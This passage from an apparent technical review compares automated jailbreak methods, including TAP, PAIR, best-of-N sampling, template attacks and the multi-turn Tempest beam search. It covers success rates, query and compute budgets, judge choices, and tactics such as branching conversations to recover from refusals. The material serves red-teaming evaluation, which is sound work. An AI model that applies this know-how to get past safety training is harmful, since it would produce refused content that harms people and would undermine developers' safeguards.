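| Mazeika and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B in place of GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 400 | — | TAP 21, PAIR 7, tied 1 |
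| Zhou and colleagues | — | GPT-4o | 240 | — | TAP 3, PAIR 0, tied 1 |
| Tseng and colleagues, closed models | — | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 630 | TAP: branching 3, width 5, depth 5; PAIR: 5 streams of 5 rounds | TAP 8, PAIR 0 |
| Tseng and colleagues, open models | — | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same set | Same limits | TAP 0, PAIR 2 |

A dash marks a setting that the main description of the experiment leaves out.

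### Where TAP kept its lead

HarmBench has 510 goals, of which 400 use only text. Half of the 400 are self-contained "standard" requests, a quarter come with a passage of context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Unlike the original TAP experiment, HarmBench does not let attacks use the final judge during the search. The final judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 using PAIR's instructions.

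TAP averaged 45.2% across 29 text models, and PAIR averaged 40.7%. The next table gives some of the rates for the 200 standard requests. The "direct request" column gives the rates for sending the goal unchanged, without an attack.

| Target | Direct request | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Koala 7B | 49.5% | 63.0% | 81.5% |
| R2D2, trained to resist GCG | 1.0% | 57.5% | 76.5% |
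| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 39.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

PAIR did relatively well on the hardest targets, the three Llama 2 and three Claude models. Across all 400 goals, neither method exceeded a 15% success rate on any of these six models. PAIR led on five and tied on the other, averaging 9% to TAP's 8%. On the other 23 models, TAP averaged 55% and PAIR 49%. This fits the earlier argument that a tree gains little when a target refuses everything in the same way, but the differences on the hard targets amount to a few goals each. The Claude results also include the effect of Anthropic's own filters, which Mazeika and colleagues couldn't switch off.

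AutoRedTeamer reports that TAP and PAIR each succeeded on 60% of goals against Llama-3.1-70B. TAP did better against GPT-4o (66% to 53%) and Mixtral-8x7B (88% to 81%), and both nearly always failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5% for TAP and 4% for PAIR). With 240 goals, the true difference on Llama could be as large as about nine points in either direction.

LJ-Bench has the most puzzling results. TAP scored higher than PAIR on all eight closed targets, two of which are the same Gemini model with different safety filters. On GPT-4o, TAP's mean harmfulness score was 4.5 out of 5 and PAIR's was 4.2. But PAIR scored clearly higher on two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaging nearly 4.5 on both. TAP had only moderate success on Llama, and on Gemma it scored little better than the unmodified questions.

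### Smaller trees and different code

In LJ-Bench, TAP could send at most 3 + 9 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 57 queries per goal, compared with 340 at its original settings. AutoRedTeamer reports an average of 762 model calls per goal for TAP on Llama-3.1-70B. Each candidate takes at most four calls, so unless the attacker needed many retries, TAP generated an average of at least 190 candidates per goal, more than three times the maximum in LJ-Bench.

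Reducing the branching factor also makes a search more likely to run out of prompts. Under the simple model used earlier, if 70% of candidates are off topic, about half of searches with a branching factor of 4 run out within five rounds, compared with three quarters of those with a branching factor of 3.

Still, tree size probably doesn't explain why the ranking reversed in LJ-Bench. TAP led on the closed models under the same limits, and its 57 queries are more than twice the 25 that PAIR could send. TAP's first round also works much like the start of three PAIR streams, so if both methods used the same attacker, some of TAP's prompts should have worked on Gemma, where PAIR's worked so well. TAP's result near the no-attack baseline looks more like a failure in one step, such as an off-topic test that rejected nearly everything or a judge that stopped the search too soon. Tseng and colleagues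 don't test these explanations, so the result is poor evidence that linear refinement suits small models better.

Small differences in code can have effects this large. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper and write a working version of the attack. For five attacks, they compared versions written from the paper alone with versions written from the paper and its official code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was 49 percentage points. The code mostly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default settings, retries and the exact output format. TAP and PAIR weren't among the five, but both depend on the same kinds of detail.

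### Different attackers and judges

PAIR would waste fewer queries with an attacker model that drifts off topic less often than Vicuna-13B did, so TAP's lead could shrink even if neither search method changed. This may have happened in AutoRedTeamer, but that is a guess without knowing which attacker model it used.

The evidence about the judge is better. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models inside each attack with Mixtral 8x7B, which they acknowledge could make the attacks less effective. They also ran TAP with GPT-4 as both target and judge and Mixtral as the attacker, then sent the finished prompts unchanged to every model. On the standard requests, these reused prompts succeeded on 82% of goals against GPT-4 Turbo and 67% against an older GPT-4. Fresh TAP searches against the same two models, without GPT-4 as the judge, succeeded on 42% and 44%, respectively.

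The prompts were presumably written for one of those two models, so for that model the main known difference is the judge. TAP seems to have lost a great deal from using the cheaper, weaker judge. This could explain much of why its lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo was 40 points in the original experiment and only 3 in HarmBench. PAIR used the same judge, but TAP relies on its evaluator for more decisions. PAIR had no matching run with GPT-4 as the judge, so it isn't clear how much it would have gained.

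Scores also depend on which model does the final grading. Tseng and colleagues had several models grade the same response, which gave advice on setting up an anonymous dating profile. OpenAI's o3-mini gave it a 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro a 3 and GPT-4o-mini a 4. The judges still ranked the attacks in much the same order. This supports relying on rankings within one experiment, but not comparing scores between experiments.

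Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target generates can move the success rate by up to 30 points when the judge only checks for refusal phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while the original TAP experiments used 150 and LJ-Bench used 600.

Another difficulty is that LJ-Bench's mean harmfulness score doesn't determine the success rate. An attack whose responses all score 4 has a mean of 4, and so does an attack with three quarters of its responses scoring 5 and the rest scoring 1. Under a strict judge that counts only 5s as successes, the first attack would succeed on no goals and the second on 75%.

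### Goals that can't separate the methods

A goal on which both methods fail, or both succeed, adds nothing to the difference between them. Both fail on most of HarmBench's copyright goals. The judge for these goals checks for the text of a song or book, so an attack fails if the model can't recite it, however good the prompt is. On Koala 7B, TAP and PAIR both failed on all 100 copyright goals. TAP leads PAIR on that model by 18.5 points on the standard requests but only 10.5 on the full set.

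The choice of goals also explains part of the gap between the success rates in HarmBench and those in AutoRedTeamer, which left out the copyright goals. On Mixtral-8x7B, the only target they share, HarmBench reports 61% for PAIR and 70% for TAP, while AutoRedTeamer reports 81% and 88%. Without the copyright goals, HarmBench's rates rise to about 72% and 85%, which reduces the gap to about nine points for PAIR and three for TAP.

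Very easy targets cause a different problem. Zephyr 7B had no training to avoid harmful output, and it complied with 83% of the standard requests when asked directly. TAP did no better, and PAIR did 13 points worse. PAIR's attacker must have spoiled some requests that would have worked unchanged, perhaps by drifting off topic. TAP therefore beat PAIR on Zephyr because it spoiled fewer requests, not because it got past more refusals. In LJ-Bench, TAP averaged 5.0 on Gemini 1.5 Pro with no variation, so a better attack could not have scored higher.

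### Whether TAP works outside its designers' hands

Benchmarks like these show well whether an attack still works when other people run it. TAP still works on a wide range of models from 2023 and 2024. Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by reproducing 30 published attacks, including TAP and PAIR, each under the conditions of its original paper as far as possible. TAP succeeded on 86% of goals against GPT-4o, where Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 94%. PAIR succeeded on 64% against GPT-4, where Chao and colleagues had reported 62%. If these runs used the original 50 goals, TAP found four fewer jailbreaks and PAIR found one more, and chance could easily account for both changes. The reproduced rates for TAP and PAIR can't be compared with each other because the targets were different.

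Over all 30 attacks, the reproduced rate averaged 0.26 points above the published one. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the typical gap was 5.7 points. The procedure favored higher rates. If an attack fell more than ten points short, an agent looked for faults in the code and tried to fix them, but it didn't do this for attacks whose rates were too high. These fixes raised the rates of six attacks by an average of 8.6 points. Without them, the average over all 30 would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. Neither TAP nor PAIR went through this step, so it can't have inflated their results.

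Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten targets, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Against GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, TAP's success rate was 0%, while another attack succeeded on 94% of goals. This suggests that TAP in its default form had fallen behind, though it might have done better with a stronger attacker.

In the same experiment, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's responses, including TAP and PAIR, averaged 71.5% on GPT-4, while attacks that sample many prompts and keep the best averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the sampling attacks did better, averaging 50.9% against 26.8%. The two groups also disguise their requests in different ways, so the reversal may have little to do with feedback.

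### Why the results don't measure efficiency

If each method keeps its own settings, a higher success rate can come from a better search or from a longer one. AutoRedTeamer is the only one of the three comparisons that reports how many queries both methods used, counting calls to any language model, not just the target. On GPT-4o, TAP's success rate was 13 points higher than PAIR's, but TAP used 683 calls per goal and PAIR used 27.

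The figures don't show how quickly either method succeeded. PAIR's reported average was 25 calls on both Mixtral-8x7B, where it usually succeeded, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it almost never did. A search that stopped at its first success should have needed far fewer calls on Mixtral. Perhaps the program continued after finding a jailbreak, or 25 is the limit on calls.

TAP and PAIR tied on Llama-3.1-70B, but TAP used 762 calls per goal and PAIR used 26, so a tester could have run PAIR 29 times on every goal for the same number of calls. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many goals those repeated runs would have solved.

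## Comparisons at an equal budget

A comparison of search methods is easier to interpret if every method has the same limit on target queries. *Fair ASR* limits each of eleven black-box attacks to 100 target queries per goal. It also records the query on which each search first succeeded, so its results give the success rate for every smaller limit.

CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception are small sets of ready-made attack templates. Best-of-N sampling needs no attacker model. The other seven attacks use one: TAP, PAIR, ReNeLLM, Rainbow Teaming, GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo. The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the researchers repeated the runs with another, Mistral-7B. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, gpt-oss-20b and 120b, and GPT-4o, all at temperature zero. Llama Guard 4 judged the responses.

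Every response from the target counted toward the cap, including refusals and responses collected during an attack's warm-up. The researchers counted attacker calls separately and did not count calls to the judge or to prompt filters. Leaving these out favors TAP because it runs an off-topic test on every candidate.

The table shows average success rates across the five targets on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests, with Qwen as the attacker.

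| Cap on target queries | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 54.4% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 99.4% |

TAP outperforms PAIR at every query cap. Best-of-N sampling matches TAP at 30 queries and beats it at 50. For two of the targets, the researchers also drew new goals from another set of requests. The curves kept their overall shape, but the intervals for some methods overlapped. Those intervals don't include variation between runs of the same attack, so small differences in the table mean little.

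### TAP against PAIR

With a single query, TAP succeeded on 82 of the 500 goal-target pairs, and PAIR on four. Tree search can't explain this gap, because neither method has received any feedback before its first query. In their standard forms, the two methods' first prompts should work about equally often, apart from any help TAP gets from its off-topic test.

The most likely explanation is that this version of PAIR sent the unchanged goal as its first prompt. The number of attacker calls supports this. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-70B, PAIR succeeded on fewer than 20% of goals with one query, so under a cap of two queries the average search sent at least 1.8. But it made only 1.55 attacker calls. Standard PAIR calls the attacker before every query, so some of these prompts must have come from a source other than the attacker. A two-query search that starts with the unchanged goal needs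 only one attacker call, so this explanation alone doesn't account for an average of 1.55. Retries after badly formatted output could account for the extra calls.

If this is right, PAIR started one query late, which matters a great deal at a cap of one query but hardly at all at a cap of 100 queries, where TAP still leads by 17 points.

TAP's lead over PAIR shrinks to 6.6 points at five queries, then grows to 8.4 at ten and 16.6 at thirty, after which it barely changes. Between the tenth and thirtieth queries, TAP gains 14.4 points and PAIR gains 6.2. TAP's first round can contain nine prompts, all written before the attacker has received a response, so much of its early success must come from trying several openings. Selection and rewriting could account for more of the later gain.

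However, *Fair ASR* ran PAIR as one chain of up to 100 rounds, not as the many short streams its designers recommend. A chain that begins with an unpromising approach can't start over, while TAP has up to nine openings. These results are good evidence that a tree beats one very long chain, but they don't show whether it beats 33 short ones, which would fit under the same cap.

TAP also did better than PAIR in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, where PAIR ran as five short streams, though TAP may have had slightly more queries.

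TAP's lead in *Fair ASR* also varies with the attacker and the goals. The researchers ran both methods on HarmBench's 200 standard requests as well. The next table gives the average success rates at 100 queries.

| Goals | Attacker | TAP | PAIR | TAP's lead in points | Targets on which TAP led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6% | 54.4% | 17.2 | 4 of 5 |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral-7B | 68.8% | 62.6% | 6.2 | 4 of 5 |
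| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 60.8% | 9.5 | 4 of 5 |
| HarmBench | Mistral-7B | 73.0% | 65.4% | 7.6 | 5 of 5 |

The 17-point lead is the largest of the four, which average about 10 points. Much of the difference comes from a single target, Llama-3.1-70B. When Mistral replaced Qwen, PAIR's success rate against that target on the JailbreakBench goals rose from 58% to 83%, while TAP's barely changed.

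On gpt-oss-120b, TAP's hardest target, PAIR did better than TAP on both sets of goals when Qwen was the attacker. With Mistral as the attacker, TAP led by 9 points on one set and 6 on the other, so the results don't consistently fit the earlier argument about uniform refusals.

### Best-of-N against tree search

The averages hide large differences between targets. These are the JailbreakBench results at 100 queries, again with Qwen as TAP's attacker.

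| Target | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31% | 74% |

Best-of-N is ahead on average because of the two gpt-oss models. On the other three targets, TAP averaged 90% and best-of-N 80%. Random sampling doesn't use the target's responses, so uniform refusals don't put it at a disadvantage.

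Best-of-N also keeps improving for longer than TAP. At 30 queries, both methods had failed in 40.4% of the pairings. Over the next 70 queries, best-of-N succeeded in 47% of its remaining pairings and TAP in 30% of its own.

TAP may have slowed down because some of its trees ran out of prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made an average of 58.5 attacker calls under a cap of 89 target queries, but it averaged only 18.8 target queries even under the full cap of 100. That is more than three attacker calls per query. If each call produced one candidate, a branching factor of 3 left an average of less than one usable rewrite per prompt, and in the simple model used earlier, such trees tend to run out of prompts. Some of the calls may have been formatting retries, in which case there were more usable rewrites per prompt than this estimate implies.

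One published average gives more direct evidence of whether TAP used its full query limit. Against GPT-4o, with Mistral as the attacker, TAP failed on 29 of the 100 JailbreakBench goals but averaged 18.1 target queries per goal. Under the paper's rule, each failure counts as 100 queries, so the mean should have been at least 29. Either the published number is wrong or the researchers counted actual queries in this case, which would mean the failed searches averaged at most 60. If TAP often stopped early, it used fewer queries than the limit it shared with best-of-N.

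The comparison would probably also change with a stronger attacker. Both attackers were 7B models, and *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* found that stronger attackers succeed more often. A stronger one could raise TAP's success rate without affecting best-of-N, although each attacker call would use more of the budget.

Other studies confirm that best-of-N is a strong baseline. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* introduced the method and reports that it works on models that take images or audio as well as text. Zhang and colleagues ran it with 100 attempts per goal and no added defence. It succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B, 92% against Qwen2.5-7B and 62% against Gemma-2-9B, while single attempts succeeded only 11%, 17% and 4% of the time.

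Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between best-of-N and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that make other models comply. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM was ahead after one attempt, but best-of-N had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, best-of-N had a success rate of 93% and ADV-LLM 75%. When a benchmark reports only one budget, its ranking of two methods can therefore depend on which budget it uses.

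### Ready-made templates

Some of the methods that beat TAP are even simpler. CodeAttack uses eight fixed templates and CipherChat uses five, with no attacker model or feedback. On JailbreakBench, CodeAttack succeeded on 91% of goals and CipherChat on 82%, compared with 72% for TAP after as many as 100 queries. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the first CodeAttack template alone succeeded on 62% of the HarmBench goals, about what TAP achieved there in five queries. DeepInception, which also uses templates, averaged only 31%.

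ReNeLLM beat TAP at every cap, and Rainbow Teaming had passed it by 100 queries, but both of these need an attacker model.

A query count doesn't include the work people did to write the templates. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a similar problem with measuring computation, since looking up a finished jailbreak in a list counts as no computation. The paper argues that such prompts have limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. A search that can write new prompts should be less affected by these patches.

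### Newer targets and a different judge

A smaller experiment in *Fair ASR* fits that argument fairly well. It tested several attacks on newer commercial models, using the 100 JailbreakBench goals and a cap of 20 queries. GPT-4o was the judge, and only its top score on a five-point scale counted as a success. ReCode, in the last column, is the paper's own attack.

| Target | TAP | Best-of-N | CodeAttack | ReNeLLM | ReCode |
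|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 7% | 33% | 31% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 2% | 11% | 54% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 12% | 11% | 21% | 46% |

TAP averaged 35% on these models, compared with 7% for best-of-N. On the older targets, best-of-N had been within seven points of TAP after ten queries. CodeAttack fell to 18% on average, although that could reflect better safety training in general rather than a patch against its templates. The experiment left out PAIR, so it can't show whether tree search was better than linear refinement on these models.

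TAP's 50% on GPT-5 is surprising because Fang and colleagues found 0% for it on GPT-5.1. The two studies used different judges and probably different attackers, so we can't tell from these results how much OpenAI improved its model between versions.

The researchers also rated how harmful the responses were on a separate scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the ratings over all goals, including failures. TAP averaged 0.584 on Claude. Its 43 successes could have contributed at most 0.43 to that average, so some of the responses counted as failures must have contained harmful material. ReCode succeeded slightly more often on Claude but averaged only 0.463.

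The same experiment included the two gpt-oss models, which allows a comparison between judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, TAP succeeded on 60% of goals against gpt-oss-20b in 20 queries, whereas it had reached only 56% in 100 queries with Llama Guard 4. On gpt-oss-120b, the rate was 31% in both setups. Five times as many queries should have produced more successes, so Llama Guard 4 either missed jailbreaks that GPT-4o would have accepted or guided the search less well. The guidance may have been worse because, if TAP relied on Llama Guard's yes-or-no verdicts for pruning, it had no graded scores to rank prompts by.

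The case for best-of-N over TAP rests on the gpt-oss results, so this weakens it. With GPT-4o as the judge and a cap of 20 queries, TAP averaged 45.5% on the two models and best-of-N averaged 34.5%. Best-of-N might still overtake TAP with more queries, but the published results don't cover larger budgets.

Zhang and colleagues chose not to judge success with a safety classifier such as Llama Guard. They found that a classifier may react to harmful intent repeated in a response that contains no harmful content. On prompts disguised as code, the classifier disagreed with their language-model judge by up to 40 percentage points, in both directions. CodeAttack's high scores in *Fair ASR* seem unaffected by this problem, at least on gpt-oss, where they were 89% and 82% with Llama Guard 4 and 86% and 76% with GPT-4o.

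### A filter that cost more than it saved

ReNeLLM screens each prompt before sending it, as TAP does, but for a different property. A classifier checks whether the rewritten request still looks harmful, and if it doesn't, the attacker rewrites it again. *Fair ASR* tests ReCode with and without this filter.

Without it, success was higher on all five targets, by between 2 and 6 points. The average rose from 77.6% to 81.0%, and the average number of attacker calls fell from 19.0 to 7.0. The gain in success is small for a sample of 100 goals per target, but the drop in attacker calls is large.

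The filter rejects requests that keep their meaning but no longer look harmful, and those are probably the most likely to get past a target. TAP's off-topic test should reject fewer of them because it checks only whether the prompt still requests the goal, but this experiment gives some reason to inspect the prompts it rejects.

### What attacker calls cost

TAP generally needs fewer target queries than PAIR to reach a given success rate, but it makes more attacker calls. The next table gives the smallest cap at which each method reached 60% in *Fair ASR* and the method's average number of attacker calls under that cap. The two rows use different goals and attackers, so they aren't comparable.

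| Target and attacker | TAP: query cap | TAP: attacker calls | PAIR: query cap | PAIR: attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 16.59 | 13 | 7.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B | 3 | 6.67 | 7 | 3.79 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP's cap on target queries is five lower than the other search's, but it makes 9.45 more attacker calls. If both searches used every query allowed, TAP would be cheaper whenever a target query cost more than about 1.9 times as much as an attacker call (9.45 / 5).

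But the query numbers are caps, while the attacker calls are averages. Many searches succeed early, so the average number of queries is below the cap. TAP reached a 30% success rate at two queries and 60% at eight, while PAIR reached the same rates at three and thirteen. If success rose steadily between those points, the average search sent about 5.3 queries with TAP and 8.4 with PAIR. TAP then saves only about three queries per search, so it is cheaper only if a target query costs at least about three times as much as an attacker call.

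Neither calculation includes TAP's off-topic checks or either method's judge calls. If each TAP candidate needs one check, each response needs one judge call, and each of these costs the same as an attacker call, the break-even price of a target query rises to that of seven or eight attacker calls.

The trade-off is more favorable to TAP on Llama-3.1-70B. TAP must save between 1.6 and 3.2 target queries on average, and it makes 2.88 extra attacker calls. Leaving out the cost of the judge and the off-topic checks, TAP is cheaper if a target query costs more than a threshold between 0.9 and 1.8 attacker calls. A query to a 70B model should cost several times as much as a call to a 7B attacker, so TAP is probably cheaper here. PAIR is cheaper for a tester who attacks a small open model with another small model.

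ReNeLLM reached 60% on Llama-3.1-8B with one target query and an average of 17.46 attacker calls, about one more than TAP needed under a cap of eight. ReNeLLM's filter is responsible for many of these attacker calls, and it also makes calls of its own that are not included in the count.

### Counting all the computation

Another way to combine these costs is to count the floating-point operations (FLOPs) that all the models carry out. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate them as twice a model's number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. For one round of PAIR, this gives

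$$c_{\mathrm{PAIR}} = 2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A,$$

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens, and the subscripts stand for the target, the judge and the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer this measure because it puts very different attacks on one scale and doesn't depend on the hardware. A tester can convert it into energy or money for a given machine.

*Fair ASR* gives two arguments for counting queries to the target model rather than computation. Companies don't reveal how much computation their closed models use, and queries expose the attacker to rate limits and account suspension, while computation on the attacker's own machine doesn't. Both measures are reasonable. Queries matter more to someone trying to avoid detection, and computation matters more to a developer who runs both models on its own hardware.

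Ehghaghi and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG and with an attack that picks one of eight templates at random for each query. They gave each attack up to ten steps per goal and ran everything ten times. On all nine models where both PAIR and the template attack ran, the template attack reached a 50% success rate with less computation than PAIR. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the template attack needed an average of 22.8 trillion operations, PAIR 38.9 trillion, and GCG about 400 trillion.

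After ten steps, however, PAIR had the higher success rate on three models and the templates on four, with two ties. The templates' advantage was mostly that they used less computation. PAIR needed only 2.5 times as much computation against a Qwen2.5 model with about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest one, in part because its attacker and judge stayed the same size.

The absolute totals are doubtful. The judge had 8 billion parameters and received about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per call, so by the formula each call took at least 29 trillion operations. But the total for the templates on the smallest Qwen model was only 8.2 trillion. The ranking could still be right if the same error affects every attack, but the totals are a poor basis for estimating how much compute an attack needs.

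Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test a tree search, but the call counts in *Fair ASR* allow a rough estimate for TAP. The estimate assumes that every call processes the same number of tokens, and it leaves out the judge and the off-topic checks. When the target is about the same size as the attacker, as with Llama-3.1-8B, TAP would need about 40% more computation than PAIR to reach 60%. With Llama-3.1-70B as the target, TAP would need 30% to 52% less. Counting the extra checks would reduce that saving.

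*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also measured success against total computation. It compared four kinds of attack: optimisation, refinement of a prompt by a language model, selection from many samples, and genetic search. Prompting attacks tended to succeed more than optimisation attacks for the same computation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started both kinds from the same state, and the prompting attacks made better progress. This supports refinement over methods such as GCG, but it doesn't help in choosing between refining a single line of prompts and searching a tree.

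They also fitted each attack's results with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off at a maximum. Feng and colleagues' basic formula for best-of-N has no such maximum, so the two can give very different predictions for budgets larger than anyone has tested.

What a tester counts can change the best way to run an attack, as well as its ranking. *Escaping Alignment* works this out for best-of-N sampling when the target's responses are random. The attacker can send N variations of a prompt and collect M responses to each. If only queries count, every query should use a new variation, because repeated responses to the same prompt share its weaknesses. But the target has to process each new prompt before it can respond, and it can reuse that work for further responses to the same prompt. If processing a prompt costs as much as r responses, the total cost is

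$$C = N(r+M).$$

In one fitted example, the best M is about 1.3 when r = 0.1, about 4.3 when r = 1, and about 9.1 when r = 4. TAP might achieve a similar saving on the attacker's side, since all rewrites of one prompt start from the same history.

### Discounting late successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that takes off points for extra target queries, on the grounds that each one gives the target's operator another chance to notice the attack. Each goal receives

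$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}.$$

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the largest number allowed. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so a success on the first query scores 1 and a success at the limit scores 0.8.

Menon and Cheng ran PAIR for 20 rounds on 100 JailbreakBench goals against three 7B models. Its success rates were 17% on Vicuna, 31% on Mistral and 60% on Zephyr, and its discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each discounted score is exactly 80% of the original rate, which means that every success received the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng confirm that their PAIR runs always used all 20 rounds. The discounted scores therefore don't show how early PAIR found its jailbreaks, and a version that stopped at the first success would have scored higher.

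The results without the discount are more useful. A single PAP rewrite, which uses one query and no feedback, succeeded on 16% of goals against Vicuna, 25% against Mistral and 61% against Zephyr, excluding a few goals for which the rewrite came back empty. PAIR's 20 rounds added at most six points. If the program judged only PAIR's last response, it may have missed earlier successes, so these results probably understate PAIR's performance. The small gain is still a reason to compare any refinement method with a good first prompt.

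The formula divides K by each attack's own limit, so a success on PAIR's twentieth query is discounted as much as a success on GCG's 250th. That seems wrong for a score meant to reflect the risk of detection, and using the same N for every attack would fix it. The penalty is also too mild to change some comparisons. If every TAP success in *Fair ASR* received the maximum discount, TAP's 71.6% on JailbreakBench would fall to 57.3%, still higher than PAIR's 54.4% with no discount.

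## Tree search over multi-turn conversations

TAP sends every prompt in a new conversation, but in a conversation tree each node is a whole conversation, and the target receives all of it before responding. With H for the history, P for a prompt and R for a response, turn t becomes

$$R_t \sim q_T(H_{t-1}, P_t), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(P_t, R_t)\}.$$

The attacker can therefore build on partial answers. Suppose again that an operator has told the target not to reveal how a novel ends. The target refuses to describe the ending but confirms that the narrator survives. With that answer in the conversation, the attacker can next ask where the narrator lives afterward. Several partial answers may lead to one that the target would have refused at the start.

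Refusals also stay in the conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. A program can avoid this by returning to the conversation as it stood before the refusal and trying a different prompt. Some linear attacks do this too, but they follow only one version of the conversation at a time.

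### What it costs to copy a conversation

Programs usually send a chat model the whole transcript with every query, so they can branch a conversation by copying the transcript. If the operator's server stores the conversation instead, the tester may have to replay the earlier prompts for each branch, and a target whose responses vary might answer them differently.

With TAP's branching factor of 4 and width of 10, five rounds take at most 4 + 16 + 40 + 40 + 40 = 140 target queries, whether the nodes are prompts or conversations. But a query on the fifth turn also carries four earlier exchanges. If all exchanges are equally long, the target has to process

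$$4 \times 1 + 16 \times 2 + 40 \times (3 + 4 + 5) = 516$$

exchanges in the conversation tree, compared with 140 in the single-prompt tree. Operators can reduce this cost by storing the processed text that branches share. If the tester has to replay every branch from the start, 516 is the number of queries.

### Tempest

Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, first released as *Siege*, apply beam search to conversations. According to the acknowledgements, an AI system called Zochi did the research and wrote the paper, and people checked the results. Each round has four steps:

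1. The attacker writes several different next prompts for each conversation the program holds.
2. The target responds to each prompt, with the full history of that conversation.
3. The judge scores each response from 0 for a refusal or a safe answer to 10 for a full answer to the goal. Scores in between measure partial compliance. A 10 counts as a success.
4. The program adds each score to its conversation's running total and keeps the conversations with the highest totals.

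The search is breadth-first, so every surviving conversation advances by one turn before any takes another. The program also discards conversations whose responses have all scored at or just above 0. Unlike TAP, Tempest shares information between branches. It collects partial answers and promising approaches from every branch and gives them to the attacker on each one.

If γ is the judge's score, the running total after t turns is

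$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma(R_i).$$

At one point, the paper also counts a conversation as a success if this total passes a threshold, so several weak answers could add up to a jailbreak. But its definition of the reported success rate requires a single response that scores 10.

TAP ranks prompts by their latest scores alone, while Tempest's total also includes earlier progress. The total can favor a conversation that has stalled. For example, a conversation that scored 6, 1 and 0 has a total of 7, and another that scored 0, 2 and 4 has a total of 6. If there is room for only one, Tempest keeps the first, although the second is improving.

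Discarding conversations that score 0 could also remove useful openings. He and colleagues found that successful attacks typically began with prompts that a safety classifier rated as safe and became more harmful later. A harmless answer to a harmless question should score 0, even if it helps a later prompt succeed.

Zhou and Arel tested Tempest on the 100 JailbreakBench goals, with Mixtral-8x22B as the attacker, GPT-4 as the judge and a limit of five turns. They compared it with two linear multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and GOAT. Crescendo escalates gradually from a harmless opening. In GOAT, an attacker model chooses among known techniques as the conversation develops.

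| Method | Conversations per goal | Target queries | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 1 | 6 | 40.0% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Crescendo | 10 | 60 | 80.4% | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| GOAT | 1 | 6 | 55.7% | 46.6% | 55.0% |
| GOAT | 10 | 60 | 91.6% | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Tempest | One tree | 44.0 to 51.8 | 100% | 97% | 92% |

The paper emphasises that Tempest succeeds in a single attempt, but one tree uses about eight times as many queries as one linear conversation. A fairer comparison is with ten linear conversations, where Tempest leads GOAT by 8 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 9 on GPT-4 and 1 on Llama. With 100 goals, the first two leads are probably not due to chance, but the third is a difference of only one goal.

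The claim that Tempest needs fewer queries doesn't hold up. The 60 queries are the cost of running all ten conversations, while the paper gives Tempest's average per successful attack. Suppose GOAT had stopped at its first success. On GPT-4, it would have needed only 6 queries for the 46.6% of goals on which one conversation was enough. Even if every other goal took all 60, the mean would have been

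$$0.466 \times 6 + 0.534 \times 60 \approx 35,$$

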